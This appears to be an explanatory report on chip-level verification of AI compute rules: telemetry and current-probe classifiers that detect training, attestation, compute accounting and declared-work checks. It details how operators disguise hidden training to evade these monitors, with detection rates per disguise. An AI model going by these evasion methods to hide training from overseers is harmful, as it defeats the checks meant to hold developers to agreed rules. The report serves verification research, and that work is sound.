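# Detecting Disallowed Training and Weight Changes with Chip-Level Checks

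## What must a chip-level check show?

AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips such as graphics processors (GPUs). Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether these chips could provide evidence that their owners follow rules about AI. The rules discussed most often either forbid or restrict certain training runs, such as those above some amount of computation, or require a company to keep running the exact model that a regulator approved. A chip-level check tests compliance with such a rule by observing the chips themselves, through their power draw, the contents of their memory, or a signed statement of the software they have loaded.

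Regulation so far has not used chip-level checks. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither measure, nor the UK's voluntary scheme, had an independent technical way to check whether those figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every run.

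### Weights and the training step

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers that the arithmetic uses. Large models have many billions of them. The weights store what the model has learned, so copying them reproduces the model and changing them produces a different one.

Training is the process that sets the weights. It repeats one step many times over, and the step has three parts. In the forward pass, the chip feeds a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the network from the loss and computes a gradient for each weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In the optimizer update, the chip uses the gradients to alter the weights. The simplest form of the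 update is

w_new = w_old − η · g

where w is a weight, g its gradient and η a small number called the learning rate. A large run makes thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months. Some developers save memory by running several forward and backward passes and adding up the gradients before making a single update, so updates can come seconds apart.

Inference, the use of a model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass. A language model makes one pass over the user's prompt (prefill), then roughly one more for each word or word fragment it generates (decode). The chip reads the weights throughout and never writes to them. Training also requires a backward pass and an optimizer update, which leave physical traces that an outside observer can look for. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in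 *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the optimizer update makes training stand out most, because memory speed probably limits it more than arithmetic does, so the chip is briefly less active.

An accelerator keeps the weights it is working on in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory mounted next to the processor. An NVIDIA H200, a common datacentre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 15 such chips to hold it. Developers therefore split a large model's weights into pieces called shards and place one on each chip. The chips exchange intermediate results and gradients over fast links, and training needs far more of this traffic than inference does. After every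 update, each chip holds the current values of its shard, so the memory of any one chip in a run always contains an up-to-date product of the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) bases a monitoring proposal on this fact.

Firmware is the low-level software that controls the hardware beneath the user's programs. On a suitable chip, it can interrupt a program, read the memory and then let the program resume, so it is the natural place to put a recorder.

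### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A verifier usually cannot look at the weights directly, because they are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Four standard computer security tools help the verifier check the weights indirectly.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A verifier who holds only the hash of a set of weights can therefore recognise those exact weights later without having seen them before. The hash does not measure similarity, though, so weights that differ by one rounding error match it no better than weights from an unrelated model.

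A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that it has not changed since. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes accelerators that would generate their own key pair, share the public key before any measuring starts, and then sign their readings.

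Secure boot makes a chip load, at startup, only system software that an approved party has signed. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that party is usually the hardware vendor, but it may be feasible to transfer the role to a verifier. Attestation lets someone far away learn what a device is running. The device reports what software or data it has loaded, normally as hashes, and signs the report with a key held in the hardware. Secure boot and attestation both fail if the owner extracts the private key or tampers with the hardware. Shavit thinks a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access could do this.

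### What counts as training

The simplest way to distinguish training from inference is to check whether the computation updates the model's stored weights or only reads them. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, counts as training under this test, though it usually takes far less computation than the first training.

Experimenters need a definition of training that they can apply to a recording. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) divides recordings of a GPU's electric current into five-second windows and labels a window as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. Windows with only part of a step are left out of the detection rates. Some runs compute every update and then discard it. These runs train nothing by the stored-weights test, but Kimpson groups them with ordinary training. That seems right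 for a current probe, which responds to the arithmetic and cannot detect whether the updates are kept. A probe can therefore flag work that a strictly worded rule would permit.

Adapter training is the easiest borderline case. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights, the adapter, which the chip adds to the base model when it runs. This is training because stored parameters change, and Rahman and Tajdari classify it that way, as do Gargiulo and Kulp. But the base weights stay bit-for-bit identical, so a rule that forbids changes to "the approved weights" misses adapter training unless it also covers adapters.

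Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is pure inference. A developer can run it on one group of chips and the updates on another, so most of the chips in a training project may never train anything. Whoever writes a limit on training computation has to decide whether this inference counts towards it, which no sensor on a single chip can determine.

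Distillation has the same structure. A large "teacher" model generates outputs, and a smaller "student" model trains on them. The teacher's chips do inference that may look the same as serving customers, and only the student's chips train. Ansari lists distillation, along with fine-tuning and splitting a run across reporting boundaries, among the ways around compute thresholds. So the stored-weights test works well for one chip over one period, but much less well for a whole project.

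### Three claims, and why one is harder

Researchers take the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the chips and must show that it is following a rule, and the verifier checks. The prover might be a company or a state, and the verifier might be a regulator, a rival government or an international body. Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant.

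How much of the machine the cheat controls also matters. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a tenant, who rents chips from a cloud company and controls only its own programs, from an operator, who owns the hardware and controls all the software on it. An operator can forge readings that a tenant cannot alter.

A verifier may want to establish that the deployed weights are the registered ones, that a declared training run happened as described, or that no disallowed training took place. These claims need quite different evidence.

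The verifier holds the hash of the registered, approved weights, and the chip has to show that the weights in its memory give the same hash. This claim concerns one set of weights at one moment, so the prover can simply present them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want a similar match for safety testing, so that the model inspectors evaluate is the one that is deployed.

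The prover backs up a declared run with a record of it, such as the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the weights, and the verifier tests whether that record leads to the finished model. Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The prover may lie about what it did, or it may truthfully declare a run that broke the rule, for instance by using prohibited biological data, and hope nobody notices.

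The record need not expose many secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that a secure processor beside each accelerator issue signed "receipts" for pieces of work. Other processors could add these up into a statement such as "this model took fewer than X FLOP" without revealing the exact figure. As with registered weights, the evidence is of something that exists, and an honest prover has good reason to produce it.

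A prover cannot directly show that no disallowed training took place, but it can show what its chips did instead. A chip that is serving customers today may have been training last month, and a complete record of one run is no evidence about a second run in another building. The prover therefore has to account for all of its chips' capacity, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, a term they take from Baker. The prover verifies all the work that ran in its datacentres, shows that none of it contributed to a forbidden run, and shows that the total, including idle time and work unrelated to AI, matches the capacity of the chips.

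Some arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Suppose the prover has C chips, each able to do a operations a day, over a period of T days, and the verifier has confirmed a share v of that capacity as innocent. The verifier can rule out a forbidden run of H operations only if the rest is too small to hold it:

(1 − v) · C · a · T < H

Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days of capacity. Shavit estimates that a training run of about 10^25 operations would take one NVIDIA H100 GPU 115,000 days at full speed, or about 13 percent of that capacity. To rule out such a run, the verifier must account for a little over 87 percent of the capacity. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needs only about 3,640 chip-days, which raises the required share to 99.6 percent. If the rule forbids a fine-tuning job that takes ten chips two days, the verifier must account for all but about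 0.002 percent, and measurements are unlikely to be that precise. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly because methods built on sampling and estimates may not distinguish a small violation from noise.

Even a full account of chip time can miss hidden computing. A chip that spends an hour on declared inference may use only part of its capacity, and a second program can train on the rest, an arrangement that Kimpson tests. An hour that the verifier has accounted for may therefore still include hidden training. Computing can also happen on chips outside the account. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn of stockpiles of chips without any monitoring hardware. They add that most real policy goals require some assurance about all relevant actors, which a guarantee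 for particular machines does not give. Baker and colleagues expect a rational cheater to target the weakest part of the system. They also note that a little hidden work on declared chips and a little on undeclared ones could add up to a large violation, and they suggest stricter thresholds for each part as a buffer.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could leave some chips out of its checks if they are shown to be unable to take part in a large training run. Their preferred version groups chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. That connection can carry text, but it is too slow to carry gradients for the usual way of training across many pods. Scher and Thiergart admit that better methods of training over slow links would weaken the argument. The approach also does little to help enforce rules on fine-tuning,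 since one pod, or even one chip, is enough for a small job.

The claim about registered weights can raise the same difficulty. It is fairly easy to show that one chip runs the approved model, but showing that no chip in the building runs any other model again means proving that something did not happen, which requires the same full account.

### Where the idea comes from

Shavit's 2023 paper set out the first detailed design. It drew on nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and inspectors have to establish which. In the proposal, firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, the prover keeps a transcript of each training run that can explain the snapshots, and governments track chips from the factory so that nobody builds up a secret stock. Shavit stated that proving a forbidden run did not happen depends partly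 on proving which runs did. The design did not cover small training runs, including the fine-tuning of existing large models.

In the same year, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued for prevention in *Provably safe systems*. They wanted GPUs that refuse to run any program without a mathematical proof, which the hardware can check, that the program meets a safety specification. Such hardware would leave much less to reconstruct afterwards. But somebody has to write the specification in formal terms, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the programs carrying these proofs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. The idea therefore does little to help enforce rules about the models that companies run now.

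Later work mostly returned to verification, with international agreements in mind. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covered ways to detect unauthorised development and left unauthorised deployment to future research. Scher and Thiergart also wrote about verification in November 2024. Baker and colleagues then described six largely independent layers of checking. One relies on features inside the chip, two on devices attached to it, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. In the design from Petrie and colleagues, the secure processor that issues receipts could also block work that breaks a rule, so the design could be used for verification or enforcement. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets such rules could easily gain great power over how people use the chips.

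This work focuses on training because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) puts it, a model's abilities came for a time from the computation spent on training it. Whether that still holds is now disputed. Nearly all of these proposals were designs on paper. In April 2026 Ansari judged that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature, including cryptographic proof of training and on-chip counters that measure computation. Experiments soon followed on the simpler question of whether a GPU is training at all. Rahman and Tajdari published theirs in June 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp in September, and Kimpson in November, and all of them included operators who try to hide the training.

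## How can a chip's power and telemetry reveal training?

A chip draws more current when more of its transistors are switching, so its power draw changes with the kind of computation it is running. The 2026 experiments all rely on this. The forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update load a chip differently, and a training run repeats them in the same order thousands of times.

### What a training step looks like on a power meter

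Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power at any moment as

P = r · F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation costs, and P₀ is the power that the chip draws anyway, through leakage and cooling for example. A meter shows only P, so a rise in power can mean more operations or more expensive ones.

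Most of a neural network's operations are matrix multiplications. In a typical layer, the forward pass multiplies the layer's input x by its weight matrix W to get the output y = Wx. The backward pass starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and computes both Wᵀg, which the chip needs for the previous layer, and gxᵀ, the gradient for the weights. The backward pass therefore does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, which explains the factor of two between them.

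The difference is visible in real recordings. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected power traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs of models serving requests. In the fine-tuning traces, each forward pass appears as a short interval of high power and each backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) timed six language models as they trained on a server with four A100 GPUs. The forward pass took 29 to 34 percent of the time, the backward pass 58 to 65 percent, and updating the weights and synchronising the chips 3 to 11 percent.

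The optimizer update does little arithmetic, but it has to read and rewrite every weight. Common optimizers also keep two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. *NOVAK* (2026) counts four memory reads and three writes per weight in efficient code for such an optimizer. For a model with 14 billion weights, at four bytes per number, the update moves about 390 gigabytes. An H200's memory can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes at least 80 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for data. The chip draws less current while they wait, so a fast enough instrument records a brief dip once per training step.

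Inference has a different power pattern from training. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power for a short time. Decode reads the weights from memory again for every token (a word or word fragment), so it draws less power for longer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models decode as having no characteristic frequency, whereas training repeats at a steady pace. But real inference can also be fairly regular. Wang and colleagues found that when a server keeps a fixed number of requests running, the requests tend to start and finish together, so the power swings repeat with each new batch.

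High power alone is weak evidence of training. A server working through a prepared queue of requests, with no users waiting, also keeps the GPU close to fully busy. *WattGPU* (2026) shows that the power draw then approaches the chip's rated maximum whichever model is running. Once a chip reaches that limit, more work makes the job take longer but barely raises the power.

Training on several chips adds another pattern. Unlike inference, training requires the chips to combine their gradients before they can start the next step, so faster chips wait for slower ones. When a 70-billion-weight Llama model was trained on eight servers, power dropped across the whole system at these synchronisation points, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025).

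### Two instruments

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that every recent NVIDIA GPU provides through the company's management library, NVML. They sampled nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, memory used, power, temperature, the two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the bus that connects the chip to the rest of the server. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chip, and it reveals nothing about the weights or the data.

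Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU types, from a laptop chip to the B200, a datacentre GPU. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and sitting idle. The researchers disguised the training in 421 of the training runs.

One reading a second is too slow to show an 80-millisecond dip. Wang and colleagues add that the built-in power sensors on two common GPUs, the A100 and H100, measure only part of the time and may average their readings, which blurs short spikes. A classifier using these counters therefore has to rely on slower patterns, such as how much the power varies or how memory use grows as a run starts.

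Gargiulo and Kulp used a faster instrument with a single channel, a Rogowski probe, which is a coil that responds to the magnetic field of a changing current. They clamped it around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. A verifier could own such a probe, whereas the counter readings pass through software that the operator may control and could use to forge them. The probe requires physical access to each monitored machine.

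Of Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 recordings, 680 cover 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They recorded each model ten times each during inference, full fine-tuning, adapter training and training with gradient accumulation (several forward and backward passes before one update). The other 250 recordings cover 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. The coil does not respond to steady current, so it cannot measure total power. The researchers also used only measurements of the signal's shape and rhythm, which do not depend on its strength.

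### The random forest

Both teams convert each recording into a list of numbers called features. Rahman and Tajdari compute 166 features over windows of 5 to 60 seconds. These include averages and spreads for each counter, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal matches itself some seconds earlier and is high when the signal has a steady rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp compute 30 features, most of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations. Nearly all of the signal from AI work lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200. Their accuracy stayed between 92 and 97 percent when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of up to 256, so a cheaper recorder might be enough.

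In both cases, the program that assigns labels based on the features is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the power repeats more strongly than some value, and ends in a label. A computer builds the tree by choosing the questions that best separate labelled examples. A single deep tree tends to memorise its examples, so the forest contains hundreds. Each tree is built from a different random selection of the examples, with only some of the features available at each question, and the trees vote on the label.

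The share of votes for "training" works as a rough probability. A regulator worried about hidden training can flag anything with a modest share of votes and accept more false alarms. A cloud company that does not want to bother its customers can require a larger share.

Both teams split the decision into two stages. One forest decides whether the work is AI, and a second decides whether AI work is training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari left absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed out of the second forest's inputs so that it would not memorise particular models and chips, and so that an operator could not defeat it by matching another chip's typical levels.

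### Accuracy on a mixed set of work

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows. It caught 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others, a false-alarm rate that becomes a serious burden across thousands of chips. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed its accuracy.

Rahman and Tajdari got these figures by cross-validation. They divided the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the groups. No run was in both the training and test sets, but many runs repeated the same program, perhaps on another GPU, so the test mostly measures whether the forest recognises programs it has already seen. When they held out whole programs instead, using only undisguised work, the average was 97.6 percent.

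The classifier also worked on new hardware. When each GPU type in turn was left out of the training data, accuracy on undisguised work from that type was above 99 percent. Classifiers trained on a single type transferred less well, and one trained on a consumer GPU was often right less than half the time on datacentre GPUs. The scores above 99 percent are hard to reconcile with the 3.06 percent false-alarm rate. All the disguised runs were training, so the false alarms must have come from undisguised work. The 3.06 percent rate is the safer figure for planning.

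Gargiulo and Kulp set a harder test by holding out whole models, so the forest classifier never trained on the model whose workload it had to classify. It correctly identified training, inference and non-AI work 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common label. Their inference recordings contain only prompt processing, with the same batch size as training. This keeps the comparison clean because only the task changes for each model, but a model that serves customers also spends a lot of time generating output (decode).

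Kimpson repeated Gargiulo and Kulp's analysis on their published recordings, using 25 features and a sampling rate about fifty times lower, and reached 90.8 percent accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp had reached about 95 percent at a similar rate, so slower sampling does not explain the whole gap. The method's accuracy on one type of chip is probably in the low to mid 90s. Nobody has yet shown that a probe classifier built on one H200 works on other GPU types.

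*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a smaller study, describes a different kind of classifier, fitted only to power traces of Llama models in training. It placed the training of Qwen, a separate family of language models, close to those traces. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were further away. Training of BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the classifier's boundary. This suggests that the rhythm is characteristic of a type of training rather than of one model, and that a verifier would need examples of every type of training that a rule covers.

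### Disguised training

An operator who breaks a rule has every reason to disguise the training, and both teams tried such disguises themselves. A forest trained on examples of a disguise catches it nearly every time, and Rahman and Tajdari report 100 percent for every family of disguise they tried. A real verifier would not have examples of an operator's newest disguise, so both teams also ran a held-out-strategy test. They trained the forest on ordinary work and all but one of the disguises, then measured how often it caught the one they had left out.

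In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses and then retrained the classifier. They built 20 families of disguise in all. Before any retraining, the classifier missed one of the disguises every time.

| Round | Type of disguise | Detection by the classifier from before that round | Detection after retraining, with the tested disguise held out |
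|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the disguise over a group of GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designing the disguise with full knowledge of the round 4 classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

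Rahman and Tajdari sometimes added new features when retraining. After round 3, they added the total energy used and the correlation between power and memory use. After round 5, they added measures of how memory use settles at the start of a run, along with more examples of ordinary inference on datacentre chips.

Held-out detection averaged 95.2 percent over the 18 disguise families from the first four rounds, and 92.2 percent with the two families from round 5 included. Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2 percent as the held-out average, but that is the cross-validation figure. An average is a generous measure here, since an operator would pick whichever disguise works best. Detection stayed below 90 percent for five of the 20 families, and one simple disguise from the first round was still caught only 59 percent of the time.

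Training spread over several GPUs was the hardest to hide, which is encouraging because the largest training runs need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between chips, including traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. But their nine counters don't include NVLink traffic, so the forest must have used something indirect, perhaps matching changes in the GPUs' power or the traffic over PCIe. They also tested only four families of multi-GPU training, all inside single servers with at most eight GPUs, so the result may not hold for clusters of many servers.

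How much the round 5 figures matter depends on who runs the check. Rahman and Tajdari call round 5 "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. A LessWrong post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues instead that two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the classifier before signing an agreement, so the operator would have it from the start. That argument seems right for treaties. A cloud company that monitors its own tenants can keep its classifier private, so the higher figures are more relevant there. The post suggests publishing the method but measuring at random, secret times.

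Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on all 17 models, which added 680 recordings. The table shows the 95 percent interval for each detection rate. It also shows the speed lost compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, which they report for four of the models.

| Disguise | Forest trained on undisguised work only | Forest also trained on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
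| Altering the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing full fine-tuning with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing adapter training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

A forest trained on all four disguises but not on the model being tested detected every recording of the first three kinds and 86 to 100 percent of the disguised adapter training. A new disguise therefore reduces detection more than a new model does.

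Hardening a classifier in this way can make it mislabel legitimate work. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened forest to new recordings, the forest labelled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training.

Neither study covers everything an operator might do. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and note that custom low-level GPU code could give finer control. Gargiulo and Kulp chose accumulation settings that put at least one complete optimizer update in every training recording, so their figures do not apply to training whose updates come more than five seconds apart.

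### Why adapter training is hardest to detect

Both teams had the most trouble detecting adapter training mixed with inference. In Rahman and Tajdari's held-out tests, detection averaged 43 percent over three versions, compared with 87 percent for full fine-tuning disguised by someone with the same knowledge of the classifier.

An adapter has only a small fraction of the model's weights, so its optimizer update moves little data and ends quickly. In Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised recordings, the update takes up about one percent of the five-second window. Their features summarise the whole window, so such a short event barely changes them.

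The other is a backward pass that needs less computation. Because the base weights are frozen, the chip can skip gxᵀ for each layer, though it still has to compute Wᵀg. That leaves about two large multiplications per layer for each training example, instead of the three needed for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing research by the company Thinking Machines Lab, similarly puts the computation for adapter training at about 67 percent of that for full fine-tuning.

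To recover these cases, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks only for the dip. It takes the strength of the current over time, finds the lowest 20-millisecond average and compares it with the median for the recording:

dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median)

A flat signal gives a value near 0, while the disguised adapter recordings typically gave about 0.68. An idle moment also produces a dip, so the rule checks that more than half of the signal at the lowest point is below 10 kHz. This is true of an optimizer update, while an idle chip gives mostly high-frequency noise. If the forest has labelled a recording as inference and the dip is deep enough and passes the frequency check, the rule changes the label to training.

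With the rule, detection of disguised adapter training rose from 48–88 percent to 98–100 percent. For the forest that had never trained on a disguise, it rose from 30–74 percent to 90–100 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold as low as they could without relabelling any of their inference or non-AI recordings, so the rule cannot add false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the forest trained on undisguised work and by 2.5 percentage points for the one trained on other disguises.

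These are very good results from one simple rule, but they are weaker evidence than the held-out tests. Although Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold using only undisguised recordings, they wrote the rule after seeing where the forest failed and tested it on the same disguise. No one has tested the rule against an operator who knows about it. Kimpson's later study could not check the result because its recordings did not include adapter training mixed with inference.

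### Does energy use give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training uses more energy per token than inference, however it is disguised. Training on a given number of tokens takes a forward pass and a backward pass that requires twice as much computation, so it uses about three times the energy of inference on the same tokens. An operator can spread that energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy-based features to become more important as evaders learn to defeat the others.

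Full fine-tuning uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and adapter training uses nearer two times as much. But a power meter measures total energy, not the number of tokens processed, so a verifier who knows only that total cannot distinguish full fine-tuning on a million tokens from inference on about three million.

Energy per token also varies. Wang and colleagues found that a server's energy per output token falls by a factor of 17 to 72 when it goes from handling one request at a time to 256 at once, because each decode step then serves many requests. A threefold difference is easy to miss in a range that wide. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy of a single operation on an A100 GPU doubled or halved depending on the values being multiplied, even in the same number format, and varied about 25-fold across formats.

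Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure datacentres in which inference drew less power than training. This is probably true of typical customer traffic, which leaves chips partly idle. The difference does not help much in catching an operator who can claim to be running busy, large-batch inference, which pushes a chip close to its power limit.

Rahman and Tajdari's experiments suggest that a chip's average load is not enough to show whether it is training. On one H100, they ran 286 configurations that involved no training and computed the arithmetic intensity of each, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. For 101 of them, or 35 percent, it fell within the range typical of training, and prefill for some small language models matched training almost exactly. They conclude that a check has to use how the signals change over time. They say the forest that separates training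 from inference relies only on the shape and rhythm of the signals, although they added total energy to the features after round 3. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe cannot measure total energy, and their classifier still reached 97 percent.

Both classifiers separate training from inference by the shape and rhythm of the signals, and an operator can change the rhythm at some cost. Even then, the energy a chip used limits how much training it could have done in a given period. Energy use is more informative when the operator has declared what the chip was running, because the verifier can then estimate how much energy that work should have used.

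### The price of a disguise

Disguises can leave traces outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 programs on a desktop computer plugged into a smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the GPU's. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. For four of the disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because they kept the computer's main processor busy. A meter on the server measures that processor's power use, which the GPU's counters leave out. Rahman has since planned a follow-up, described on the funding site Manifund under the title *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, that adds a current probe, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors to a set of consumer GPUs.

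Disguises also slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp measured speed losses of 28 to 69 percent, so the same training takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The losses for adapter training may be understated, because they are measured against full fine-tuning, which is generally much slower than undisguised adapter training. A 90-day run would take 35 to 203 days longer on the same chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding training in this way makes no economic sense at the scale of the largest models.

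The LessWrong post objects that this deters only people who care about the cost, and that an actor preparing for catastrophic misuse can pay and wait. The argument is even weaker for small jobs, whatever the motive. At the largest loss Gargiulo and Kulp measured, a two-day fine-tuning job would take six and a half days.

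## Can a verifier check declared work instead of searching for training?

A classifier trained on examples of hidden training does worst on disguises its builders did not think of. A verifier can avoid this problem by recording the signals a chip produces during permitted work and later flagging anything that departs from those recordings. This declared-work check needs no examples of forbidden work, but it does require the prover to declare every kind of work its chips will do.

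A declared-work check also leaves a cheat far fewer ways to pass. Hidden training can get past a classifier in many ways, since it only has to look unlike ordinary training. To pass a declared-work check, it has to produce the signals of one particular declared job, such as serving a certain model on a certain chip.

### Where the recordings come from

Scher and Thiergart proposed a version in which inspectors visit the prover's datacentre and get temporary access to its code. The prover runs its most common permitted jobs, and the inspectors confirm from the code what is running while they record power draw, network traffic and other signals as "signatures" of those jobs. Afterwards the inspectors watch only the signals, and they need to see code again only when the signals stop matching the signatures or the prover introduces a new kind of job.

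Checking declared work is meant to avoid two weaknesses of a classifier that a verifier has trained on its own chips. The classifier may not transfer, because the prover may use different models, software or even chip designs. A state can also distort the signals its chips give off. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training keeps a chip 40 percent busy and inference 20 percent, so a state could make training match inference by running it at half speed, a slowdown it might accept.

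Checking declared work exposes some of the prover's most sensitive information to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site for a time with limited contact with their home country. They also expect a signature to depend very little on the content of the prompts, so a model should produce much the same signature whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore record the signature using harmless prompts and never see the sensitive ones. A harder problem is that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running.

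Baker and colleagues describe a hybrid approach in which the prover declares a job and the verifier records its signature by running the same job on its own similar chips in a secured cluster. The verifier then counts how many of the prover's chip-hours match the signatures of declared jobs and uses that count in compute accounting. Inspectors don't have to read code in the prover's datacentre, but signatures learned on the verifier's chips have to transfer to the prover's.

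Baker and colleagues point out two ways to cheat this version. The verifier's copies of the chips could contain a backdoor, a hidden function that makes them produce a false signature. The prover might also find a way to complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, which would free the remaining hours for other work. They want signatures of specific jobs because they consider labels such as "training" or "inference" too imprecise to verify compliance with most rules.

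| | Scher and Thiergart's signatures | Baker and colleagues' hybrid | Classifier trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used for the recordings | The prover's | The verifier's | Usually the verifier's |
| Examples of forbidden work | None | None | Ordinary training and, ideally, disguised training |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work is undeclared | The work is undeclared | The work resembles training |
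| Main weakness | The prover may tamper with the recordings | Signatures may not transfer, and the chips may have backdoors | New disguises, and poor transfer to other chips |

### How Kimpson tested the idea

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a declared-work check with external sensors against an operator who hides work. The November 2026 study most closely follows Scher and Thiergart's version because its recordings come from the chip under inspection.

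Kimpson used one H200 and the same kind of clamp-on current probe as Gargiulo and Kulp, and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. Every AI job used the same small language model, with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and an idle chip. The forbidden work was ordinary training and five disguised forms of it. One alternated training with inference in short slots (time-sharing), and another ran training as a second program beside inference (co-location). Two changed the timing of the training steps, and the last lowered the chip's power limit.

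The detector is an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data. It is a one-class model, meaning it needs only examples of normal data, whereas a random forest needs labelled examples. Kimpson turned each five-second window of current into 25 features and built the forest from 680 windows of declared work.

To build one tree, the program takes a random sample of those windows, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way until each window is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. An unusual window is quickly separated from the others, while a typical window takes many splits because so many others resemble it. The forest contains 500 such trees, and the score of a window x is

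s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

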